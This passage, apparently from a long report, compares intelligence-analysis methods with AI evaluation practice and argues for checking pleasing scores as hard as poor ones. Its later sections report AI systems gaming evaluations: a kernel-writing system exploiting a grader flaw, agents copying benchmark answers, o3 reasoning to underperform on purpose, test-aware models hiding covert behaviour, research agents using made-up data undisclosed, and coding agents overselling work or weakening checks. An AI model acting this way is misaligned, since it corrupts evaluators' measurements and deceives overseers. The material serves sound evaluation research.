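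The reviews showed the president a disagreement that a single report would probably have hidden by giving one figure. They don't seem to have changed the decision, though, and the outcome can't settle who judged the evidence best. Suppose one person had rated the event at 95% and another at 40%, and we had trusted them equally beforehand. The first person's estimate is only about 2.4 times the second's, so the outcome would raise our trust in the first person from 50% to about 70%.

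A low estimate can also be reasonable even when the event happens. If the red team had reviewed fifty such compounds, we could check whether the events it rated 40% likely happened about 40% of the time. With one compound, we can't tell whether the team made a useful correction or doubted a sound conclusion without good reason.

### Heuer's grid

The best-known method for weighing evidence in intelligence is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst draws a grid with every plausible explanation across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and marks whether it fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces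 of evidence, and notes what future observations would change it.

Here is a small grid for Iraq's aluminium tubes, drawn up with hindsight from the commission's account:

| Evidence | For centrifuges | For rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could work in a centrifuge | Fits | Fits |
| Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before | Fits | Fits |
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Fits, as a cover story | Fits |
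| They matched rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996 | Hard to explain | Fits |

Most agencies relied on the two facts in the first two rows, but only the last row distinguishes between the explanations. An analyst who filled in the grid honestly would have had to ask why a centrifuge programme needed tubes of exactly that size. A determined analyst could still have written "fits, as a disguise" in the last row, and then no row would have distinguished between the explanations.

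The grid also loses information. Suppose that all tubes bought for centrifuges could work in a centrifuge, but only half of the tubes bought for rockets could. The first row would then double the odds in favour of centrifuges, although both cells are marked "fits". Three independent rows like this would multiply the odds by eight, but the grid would still show a tie. Heuer wanted analysts to concentrate on evidence against each explanation, which is a sensible correction for people who only collect supporting evidence. But analysts who took this advice literally would ignore evidence that a careful calculation would count.

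### Testing the grid

Paul Lehner, Leonard Adelman and colleagues published one of the first controlled tests in 2008. They asked 24 people, some with experience of intelligence work, to explain the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The participants received evidence in batches and considered several explanations, including an accident and sabotage. One group used ACH and the other used no particular method.

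Both groups showed confirmation bias. People largely agreed on whether an item supported or contradicted an explanation, but gave more weight to items that supported the one they preferred. ACH reduced this bias only among people without professional experience in intelligence. With so few participants, the difference between novices and professionals may be due to chance. Still, the result shows a weakness in the grid, because people can mark the cells correctly and still be biased in how much weight they give each row. An evaluator might agree that a leaked answer file counts against a score of 78% and then decide that it hardly matters.

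Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or not. The analysts had to work out which group a person belonged to from statistics about each group, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

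In 2018 Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had reported on the accuracy of 50 analysts with a similar task. Those who used ACH were better at recognising which information was useful, but the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate overall. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts. These two steps cut the average error by 61% and did not require analysts to question their own judgements.

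A trial with 25 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, so these studies could have missed a modest benefit. A larger study made that less likely. In 2020, Karvetski and Mandel ran a trial of ACH with 227 people, who had to judge between two explanations using sources of uneven reliability. If the groups were about equal in size, the study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. On several tests of whether people's probabilities were consistent with one another, the ACH group did no better than people who used no technique.

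Martha Whitesmith ran experiments comparing people who judged an intelligence scenario using a version of ACH taught by the British government with people who judged it in their own way. The method did not reduce the share who showed confirmation bias or the share whose judgement depended on the order in which the information arrived. The second result matters for evaluators, who nearly always see the headline score before any transcripts.

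None of these experiments directly measured the scrutiny gap. Lehner's came closest by comparing the weight people gave to evidence for and against a conclusion they favored, but they had formed that preference during the task and had no stake in the conclusion. The others measured accuracy or consistency. Accuracy could drop because people missed errors or because they doubted sound conclusions, and the published averages don't separate the two.

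### What the reviews found

US intelligence agencies adopted ACH, devil's advocacy, red teams and related methods under the name of structured analytic techniques. After Iraq, the 2004 law that reorganised US intelligence required the agencies to provide for alternative analysis, though hardly anyone had tested it. In a 2016 RAND study, Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques. In a pilot study of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than those that didn't. However, this may be because analysts mostly used the techniques on questions that already had many plausible outcomes, and covering more outcomes doesn't make the favoured one more likely to be right.

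Stephen Coulthart (2017) looked for evidence on twelve core techniques and found it very uneven. Devil's advocacy had some experimental support, mostly from the management research described earlier, while other techniques had hardly been tested. An agency that adopts all twelve can't assume that evidence for one applies to the others.

Welton Chang and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic objection, which applies equally to doubt prompts for AI results. Most biases have an opposite. People can be overconfident or underconfident, and they can cling to an old view or abandon it too quickly. The techniques correct in one direction, and nobody measures whether they overcorrect. American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990, and their determination not to repeat that mistake helped cause them to overestimate it in 2002. An agency that counts only the errors it missed will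 not detect its false rejections.

In the same review, Chang and colleagues question whether breaking a problem into cells makes judgements more reliable. A grid with ten pieces of evidence and four explanations requires forty small judgements, and each can vary from person to person and from day to day. The errors might cancel out, or they might add up to more noise than in one overall judgement. When they wrote, nobody had tested this on the techniques in use.

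### The case for a written record

Practitioners reply that even if these procedures don't improve accuracy, a grid, a critic's paper or a list of assumptions lets somebody else see how an analyst reached a conclusion and challenge one step of it. The veterans of Israel's devil's advocate office similarly value the office for exposing assumptions. They also complain that analysts often write their arguments too vaguely for anyone to attack.

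The inquiry into Iraq shows how much work an audit takes without such a record. The Senate committee's staff spent a year on it, interviewed more than 200 people and received over 30,000 pages in reply to their requests. They tried to ignore investigators' postwar findings until they had finished with the earlier material, so that they would see the evidence as the analysts had. In October 2003 they asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the official view. The agencies replied in early November that they were working on it and had meanwhile found six more volumes of supporting material. The contrary material arrived in late November. If analysts had listed the evidence against their conclusion in 2002, the staff could have started with that list.

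Dhami's trial exposed a weakness in this argument. A record helps an auditor only if it describes the reasoning people actually used, and the trained analysts skipped steps. Someone who has already decided can fill in a grid afterwards to match. The argument can also be tested, although people often use it as a reason not to test. Researchers could plant errors in a set of assessments, attach a grid to half of them, and compare how many errors outside reviewers find in each half.

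### Where the comparison with AI evaluation breaks down

An AI evaluator can usually rerun a test, change the grader, disconnect the internet or give the same tasks to an older model, whereas an analyst in October 1973 could not observe Egypt massing its army again under slightly different conditions. Much of intelligence tradecraft is therefore a second-best option for evaluators. For example, an evaluator can give a grader fifty wrong answers and count how many it accepts, rather than debate whether it might be too lenient, as an analyst would.

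A grid could still help an evaluator decide what to run. Suppose a score has jumped, either because the model is better or because answers leaked. A high pass rate fits both explanations, but fresh, unpublished tasks of similar difficulty would separate them, because a better model should keep most of its advantage while a model that had found the answers should lose it. The evaluator can use the grid's empty or uninformative rows to choose the next test, and can often have the result by the following day.

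Evaluators sometimes face problems similar to those of intelligence analysts. They may be unable to repeat a test because the developer has withdrawn the model or another run would cost too much. A model may also hide an ability, in which case a low score is weak evidence that the ability is absent. An evaluator who suspects this should remember the arithmetic of the Iraqi searches and decide before the test which results would count against the suspicion. Otherwise, the evaluator could take a high score as proof that the model is dangerous and a low score as proof that it is hiding the ability.

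The greater difference is how quickly people learn whether a doubt was justified. Israel's devil's advocate office may wait years to find out, and many of its warnings are never clearly confirmed or refuted. An evaluation team could log every objection, the check that followed and what it found. After reviewing a hundred results, the team could calculate what share of objections had exposed a real fault, whether they exposed more faults in high scores or low ones, and how many sound scores it had marked down and later restored.

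## Records from AI evaluation

AI evaluators have begun to publish accounts of scores that they later had to correct. Each account exists because someone looked for a fault and found one, so readers can't use these accounts to estimate how common faults are or how many faults that inflate scores go unnoticed. The accounts do record who asked for a recheck and whether the people who did it also rechecked the results they liked.

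### A hundredfold speedup

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that do most of an AI model's arithmetic on graphics chips. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard software library (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

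Outside users soon tried the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. In Sakana's own paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) credit another user with finding the cause. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, wrote that the system had "essentially marked its own homework". Sakana apologised. Its chief executive, David Ha, said that preliminary corrected gains were closer to 10% to 100%, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% gain is a doubling, so the best case fell from a hundredfold speedup to about twofold.

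Halfacree reports that Sakana had already discarded some early results after catching its system reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. In the amended paper, the researchers write that they "sanity-check our top kernels" for accuracy and for code that exploits the test. They missed this case even though they knew the system had cheated before and were checking for it.

A plausibility check could have helped because it doesn't require anyone to guess how the system cheated. A kernel has to read its inputs from memory and write its outputs back, and a chip can only move data so fast. Suppose an operation involves 300 million bytes, too many for the chip's fast cache, and the memory moves 3 trillion bytes a second. The shortest possible time is:

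300 million / 3 trillion = 0.0001 seconds, or 100 microseconds

If PyTorch takes 1,000 microseconds, no correct kernel can be more than 10 times faster, so one that appears to be 100 times faster must have skipped some of the work. Sakana also had a warning in its own data, because its code ran the benchmark twice "with wildly different results", as Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out.

Rejecting every large speedup would have been too crude, because some are legitimate. A diagonal matrix has only zeros off its main diagonal, and a program that multiplies by it in the ordinary way spends nearly all its operations on those zeros. A kernel that skips them can legitimately be many times faster. Sakana reported a speedup of about 57 times on this operation, and a rule against anything above tenfold might have rejected a sound result.

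Six days earlier, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, had published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which reports results on a modified version of the same benchmark. The team removed 45 tasks, many because a program could have passed by storing old outputs. The team then read solutions by hand and removed one result that was "way too fast", apparently because the program had picked up the correct answer from reused memory. It kept other large gains, the highest of which was thirtyfold. Lange and colleagues knew of METR's filtering but kept the original tasks to compare their results with earlier ones.

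The way Sakana searched for fast kernels also made false results more likely to reach the headline. The company's archive holds 30,615 kernels for 250 tasks, or about 122 per task, and the search favoured the fastest ones that passed. Suppose one kernel in 1,000 gets a falsely fast time. The chance that a given task has at least one such kernel is:

1 − 0.999^122 ≈ 0.11

A fault that affects 0.1% of kernels could then produce the winner for about 11% of tasks. An error that makes a kernel look slow does much less damage, because another kernel takes its place. Choosing the best of many attempts therefore favours errors that make results look better, even if the evaluators are impartial, so a team that works this way should check the winners more carefully than the rest.

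Sakana has since replaced its announcement with a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. In the abstract, Sakana introduces a stricter benchmark and says the kernels beat PyTorch in practical applications, but no longer mentions a speedup of 10 to 100 times.

### High scores without the work

Other evaluators have found that undeserved passes are a general problem. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), collects several cases. Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught agents searching the internet for answers to the benchmarks they were taking. When it blocked a website that hosted many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no agent could pass honestly.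 Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

Impossible tasks let evaluators count false passes without first suspecting a particular result, because the correct score is known in advance to be zero. NIST also argues that evaluators shouldn't worry about whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule. If it passed in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the score measures the wrong thing, and models that did the task as intended look worse by comparison.

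*Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that an automated audit of 13 popular benchmarks confirmed 45 ways to score without doing the tasks. A loophole's existence doesn't prove that any published score depended on it, so someone still has to check what the agents did.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges. Most of what it reported would have lowered scores. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, typically by submitting an apology as its answer. The institute concluded that it could not say whether that model could solve the tasks it had refused.

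Because these were tests of a dangerous ability, faults that lowered the score could have made the model look safer than it was.

The institute's staff read by hand only transcripts of failed attempts. Their one check that could have exposed false passes was a search for transcripts so short that the model must have guessed the answer or the grader must have been broken, and they found none. Automated scans also covered some solved tasks, but they looked for refusals and odd language. All of these checks could have missed a model that had found a shortcut.

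### When a low score gets a second look

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In 2025, a team at Princeton University tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it and reported a score of 42% with the team's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, then told the team that the model did much better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and that the benchmark contained grading errors.

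*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes the outcome of the team's three days of checking. Changing the scaffold raised the score to 78%. The team then accepted the model's answers on eight tasks affected by grading problems and removed a ninth task, whose data had disappeared from the internet. These changes raised the score to 95%.

Both figures in the first increase describe real combinations of a model and a scaffold, so the increase did not come from correcting an error. Claude Code didn't help every model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the Princeton scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

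The second increase did correct errors, and one of them is instructive. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. With three runs, the standard formula is:

average ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ average ± 5s

Here s is the standard deviation of the three runs. If all three give the same number, s is zero, and the grader rejects an answer that differs only in its last decimal place. Carlini noticed this fault. But the same formula can be very lenient when the runs vary. If they give 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, s is 0.02 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.72 to 0.92, which may include some wrong answers that a review of failures would miss.

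The team does not describe a similar check of the answers that the grader had accepted. The percentages correspond to 35 passes out of 45 before regrading and 42 out of 44 afterwards. If three of the 42 were undeserved, the true score would be 89%, so the conclusion that agents had nearly solved the benchmark would probably still hold. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because this is the only entry on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard with a manually validated score, and readers may compare it with models whose failures nobody regraded.

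Carlini's employer benefited from the correction, but the errors were real and the Princeton team verified them. Still, developers have a strong reason to report faults that lower their models' scores and much less reason to report faults that raise them. Scores on a leaderboard that corrects the faults people report could therefore drift upwards even if every correction is right.

The team argues that people should check the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark by hand, because these failures often come from the grader. That is sensible, but checking only failures would miss errors like one the team mentions in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark that once counted empty responses as successes. The team planned to test agents next on a private set of papers, which should be a better check on the 95% result because nobody would have corrected those tasks while looking at this model's answers.

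METR has published corrections to results that were too low and to results that were too high. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led it to understate the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. METR also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later described an error in how METR constrained that curve. Fixing the error lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

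These two corrections show that METR was willing to publish bad news as well as good, but they do not show that it searched equally hard for both. The first error was in how METR scored tasks and the second was in how it analysed the scores, so neither correction shows whether METR reread the successful runs.

### Physics answers marked wrong

In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the internet. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

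The researchers mention no similar recheck of the answers they had marked right. This matters less than it did on CORE-Bench, because the answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess. If a model and a physicist independently reach the same number, both are probably correct. A wrong answer would be marked right only if it matched a wrong solution. Checking mainly the mismatches is therefore a good use of an expert's time, for the same reason that it makes sense to investigate large jumps when most of them are artefacts.

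But the models' answers were not always independent of the physicists' solutions. Some of the physicists had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so a model might have matched a mistake that another model had introduced. After the final runs, the researchers also discovered that two questions left some conventions open. They widened the grading key to allow for the choices they had seen agents make, which may well have been fair but could only raise scores.

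As another check on successes, an automated analysis of the runs without internet access found no agents that had escaped their restrictions.

A larger audit gives better evidence of what a recheck of failures misses. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-examine six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) because models' low scores didn't match physicists' experience of using the models. Of 308 apparent errors, the reviewers attributed 194 to the question or the reference solution, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged over repeated attempts.

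| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Questions before / after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | Those it always failed | 202 / 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | Those it always failed | 100 / 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | Those it always failed | 100 / 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | Those it always failed | 100 / 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All | 50 / 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
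| CritPt | 56, whatever the result | 70 / 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the first four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They removed the flawed ones, but any flawed question that the model had passed at least once stayed in.

Reviewers checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found faults in 30, leaving 20 sound ones. The model had originally scored 61%, which means it passed about 30.5 questions on an average attempt. Even if it passed all 20 sound questions, at least 10 of its passes, or about a third, were on questions the reviewers considered flawed.

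A model may deserve its pass on a flawed question, for example if the question omitted a convention that the model guessed correctly. After the reviewers repaired 29 questions and removed one, the model's score still rose by 26 points, so the general finding doesn't depend on checking only failures. But some of the corrected scores may be too high. If 30 of the 116 questions left in HLE-Physics were flawed and the model always passed them, removing them would lower its score from 79% to about 71%.

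The reviewers could also see the model's answers, which could have made them more likely to doubt a reference solution that disagreed. In a stricter audit, physicists would solve each question before seeing either answer, and would review a random sample of passes along with the failures.

### Low rates of misbehaviour

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, which makes a low rate of misbehaviour hard to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues report signs that models detect tests. Some web-browsing agents wrote that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and copied its answers. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

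In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test. In further experiments, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, and the researchers concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement.

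A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens in a share r of the runs. If it misbehaves in a share m of all runs, then its rate when it doesn't recognise a test is:

u = m / (1 − r)

If the measured rate is 0.5%, u is 1% when the model recognises half the tests and 5% when it recognises nine out of ten. Evaluators can't easily measure r, the share of tests the model recognises, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

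Discounting every safe run in which a model mentions testing could throw out sound evidence, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would have. It would be better to make the scenarios more realistic, or to vary the clues that they are artificial, and see whether the rate of safe runs changes.

Training a model on cases like those in a test can also produce a misleadingly good score. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic tried several methods of making older Claude models behave better. Training a model directly on cases like the test's improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits, so the better score was poor evidence of better behaviour in general.

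The researchers could see this only because they had a second measure. A separate audit can give people a reason to doubt good news, as the conflicting cholesterol readings did in Renner's study, provided evaluators run it no matter how pleasing the first result is.

### The case for reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues argue in their May 2026 paper that a score alone can't support the conclusions people draw from it. A pass doesn't show that the agent has the ability being tested, that it would be useful outside the test, or that it acted safely during the test. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then decides to answer honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it, and the difference is visible only in the transcript.

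Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading transcripts. Some people would rather fix the benchmarks, but designers can't foresee every shortcut that a more capable agent will find. Others say that a success counts however the agent achieved it. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what will happen elsewhere, where a shortcut may not work. The most practical objection is that transcripts are too long for people to read, so evaluators will hand them to language models, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues think that finding one kind of behaviour in a transcript is easier than doing the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely can be more useful than running the test again.

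Their study of τ-Bench Airline provides figures on that last point. They identified the 25 faulty tasks by hand, asked two language models to look for them too, and compared all the results with an Amazon team's separate review of the benchmark.

| Reviewer | Faulty tasks flagged, out of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |

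These figures approximate a detection rate and a false rejection rate. The models found nearly all the faults but objected to between a third and a half of the sound tasks, so deleting every flagged task would have removed much of the benchmark. The figures depend on the researchers' own judgements being correct, and the disagreement with Amazon's team suggests that a few may be wrong.

The study provides little evidence about faults that make results look better than they are, because the researchers started from tasks that agents almost never passed and told the language models to stop if a run had not been marked as a failure.

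The published averages show that the resulting correction was one-sided. Agents passed an average of 10.4 of the original 50 tasks (20.8%) on all five attempts, and 10.0 of the 25 tasks that remained (40.0%). The 25 deleted tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4 of those passes, a pass rate of less than 2%. Any tasks that were too easy to pass would still be in the corrected benchmark.

That doesn't make the correction wrong, since the faults included records with conflicting dates and expected answers that broke the airline's own policy. The researchers also used transcripts to look for unflattering behavior, counting how often a simulated customer talked an agent into breaking the rules, for instance by granting a refund the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

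### Rules for checking good results

In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recommends that researchers spend an hour or two looking at some of the test data, the system's outputs and the scores, and that they look harder when results are "too good to be true". When a student reported that a simple model had achieved 100% accuracy on a difficult task, Reiter replied that the model had probably seen the test data.

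That was a reasonable suspicion, but somebody would still have to confirm it before discarding the result. Reiter also describes two systems that had exactly the same performance, which turned out to be caused by a software bug. A team that investigated only impressive scores would have missed the bug.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* comes closer to a formal procedure. CAISI has language models review transcripts and sometimes asks them to flag any successful solution that differs from the expected one. CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewer models, which flag too much, and have people check what they flag. Giving the models the intended solution made them more reliable, and combining several models reduced the effect of any one model's mistakes.

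Every pass can trigger this check, including ordinary ones that Reiter's test would miss, so nobody has to notice that a score is suspiciously high. The human review also gives some protection against rejecting unexpected but valid solutions. But CAISI doesn't report how many false passes its reviewers caught or how many valid ones they wrongly flagged.

None of the evaluators described here requires extra review when a good result exceeds a set score or differs from the evaluator's forecast by more than a set amount. None reports a scrutiny gap.

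Checking a random sample of passes takes little work and would be a first step towards measuring the rate of false passes. If a team carefully reads 30 randomly chosen passes and finds that the agent earned every one, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten of all the agent's passes are false. Reading 30 randomly chosen failures would give a comparable figure for errors that lower scores, and publishing both figures would show which kind of error the team's usual checks were missing.

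## Tests of doubt prompts with AI reviewers

AI models now run experiments, grade other models' transcripts and draft evaluation reports, so the reviewer who should doubt an unexpectedly good score is often a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, and public benchmarks and automated auditing tools scored the results.

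An AI reviewer may lack a human evaluator's desire for a high score, but it can still check good results less carefully than bad ones. It learned from text written by people who do this, and its training may have rewarded output that only looked successful. However, a team can include the same doubt prompt in every AI review, which is hard to do with busy people.

### A number puzzle for language models

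In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason, who also devised the card puzzle used by Dawson and her colleagues, told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected the rule was "even numbers" might propose 4, 6, 8 and 2, 6, 10, hear "yes" both times, and announce the wrong rule. The real rule was that the numbers increase. Proposing 1, 3, 5 would have exposed the mistake, because that set breaks the suspected rule but still gets a "yes".

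Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had proposed an average of 1.79 sets that broke their own guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a similar puzzle to language models in eleven set-ups, six of which had the model write out its reasoning before answering. In each set-up, the model played 80 games of 45 rounds, and in each round it guessed the rule and then tested a set of numbers. Models in every set-up mostly tested numbers that fitted their current guess, and only between about 12% and 42% of tests used numbers that did not.

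The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" has the model pick a feature of the last set it tested and propose a set that is opposite in that respect. "Dual goal" has it look for two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The answer to a test is then "DAX" or "MED", so neither answer sounds like a failure. These averages are calculated from the published results:

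| Games in which the model found the rule | No prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with written reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but this matches only the six set-ups with written reasoning. The prompts helped much less, or did harm, when the model had to answer straight away. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model, gained the least of the six, going from 73% to 78% with either prompt. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so stronger current models may have less to gain.

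Qwen3-14B improved from 34% to 58% with the dual-goal prompt while writing almost the same amount per turn, so the benefit didn't come only from longer reasoning. It may not have come only from testing opposites either, since QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% with the "think in opposites" prompt while the balance of its tests hardly changed.

A test that fits the current guess can also be a good test if its result could refute the guess. One of the games started from −9, 55, −71, and a model might guess that all the numbers must be odd. If the real rule is that the middle number is the largest, testing the odd numbers 3, 5, 7 gets a "no" and refutes the guess. Running an apparently improved model on fresh tasks is the same kind of test.

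The models had no reason to prefer one rule to another, so the study provides no evidence about the scrutiny gap. The success rate is a little like a detection rate, because finding the rule usually means discovering that an earlier guess was wrong. But a game counted as a success if the model named the right rule at any point, even if it later abandoned it, so false rejections would not show up in the score.

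### Training a model to doubt

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the prompt unnecessary. They recorded what models did when told to think in opposites, then trained models on 72,000 examples to produce the same tests without the instruction. The final evaluation used puzzles with different rules from those in training.

Qwen3-32B found the rule in 64% of games after this training, compared with 41% before it and 61% with the prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, went from 21% to 59% after training on answers the larger model gave with the prompt. Training on the larger model's ordinary answers raised it to 44%, so much of the gain came from learning from a better model.

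The researchers then tested the trained models on a different puzzle, which involved working out which objects switch on a machine and whether it needs one or all of them. Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these after training on the number puzzle, compared with 57% before. With the prompt and no training, it solved 86%. The smaller model improved by at most 6 points, which could be chance.

A habit learned on one puzzle therefore carried over to another, at least in the larger model, though the prompt still worked better. Both puzzles give a clear answer to every test, and nobody has shown that a model trained this way would read more transcripts after a pleasing benchmark score.

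### Picking the experiment that looks best

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Sakana AI, which made The AI Scientist v2, also made the AI CUDA Engineer.

Researchers in this field normally fit a method on training data, choose between methods on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Someone who chooses by test score instead will publish a figure that is too high. If five methods are all 70% accurate and the test has 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average if their errors are independent.

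To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues invented a task about patterns of coloured shapes, which no model could have memorised. They took 20 research projects and picked five experiments from each that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. In a second version, they reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They had each system choose the most promising experiment 200 times in each version.

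| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores about half the time. Reversing the scores would have made no difference if the systems had ignored them. An experiment that does badly on two parts of the data and very well on the third is probably an artefact, so a careful reviewer would have investigated it before choosing it. However, the study didn't test a doubt prompt, because the systems only had to choose an experiment and weren't asked whether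 anything looked wrong.

Another experiment came closer to an unexpectedly good result. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect method could score only about 80% or 70%. They told the systems that this was the best score anyone had achieved. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in 4 of its 20 runs.

The researchers looked for systems that accessed the test data and found none. In these runs, the system had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. A reviewer who knew the ceiling could have caught all four cases without reading any code, just as a reviewer who knows the limit on how fast a kernel can run could catch an impossible speed.

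### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor. It looked for four kinds of fault: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only flattering measures, and selecting experiments by their test scores. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, 100 with the fault and 100 without. The researchers had planted some of the faults.

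| What the auditor saw | Detection rate | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | 47% | 44% |
| The paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% |

The auditor performed at about chance level when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code raised the detection rate and lowered the false alarm rate, and a general instruction to be more suspicious would be unlikely to do both. The researchers recommend that journals require logs and code. All four faults tend to make a result look better, so the figures can't show whether the auditor scrutinizes good and bad results differently.

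A false alarm rate of 30% is a serious problem when faults are rare. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, this auditor would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 others, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. An obvious remedy is to have a second reviewer recheck every flagged project.

### Rechecking only the accusations

In August 2026, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model judged whether the agent had oversold its work, for instance by claiming that tests it never ran had passed, or had weakened a check on its work without permission. The judge marked the worst cases as severe. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe weakening of checks.

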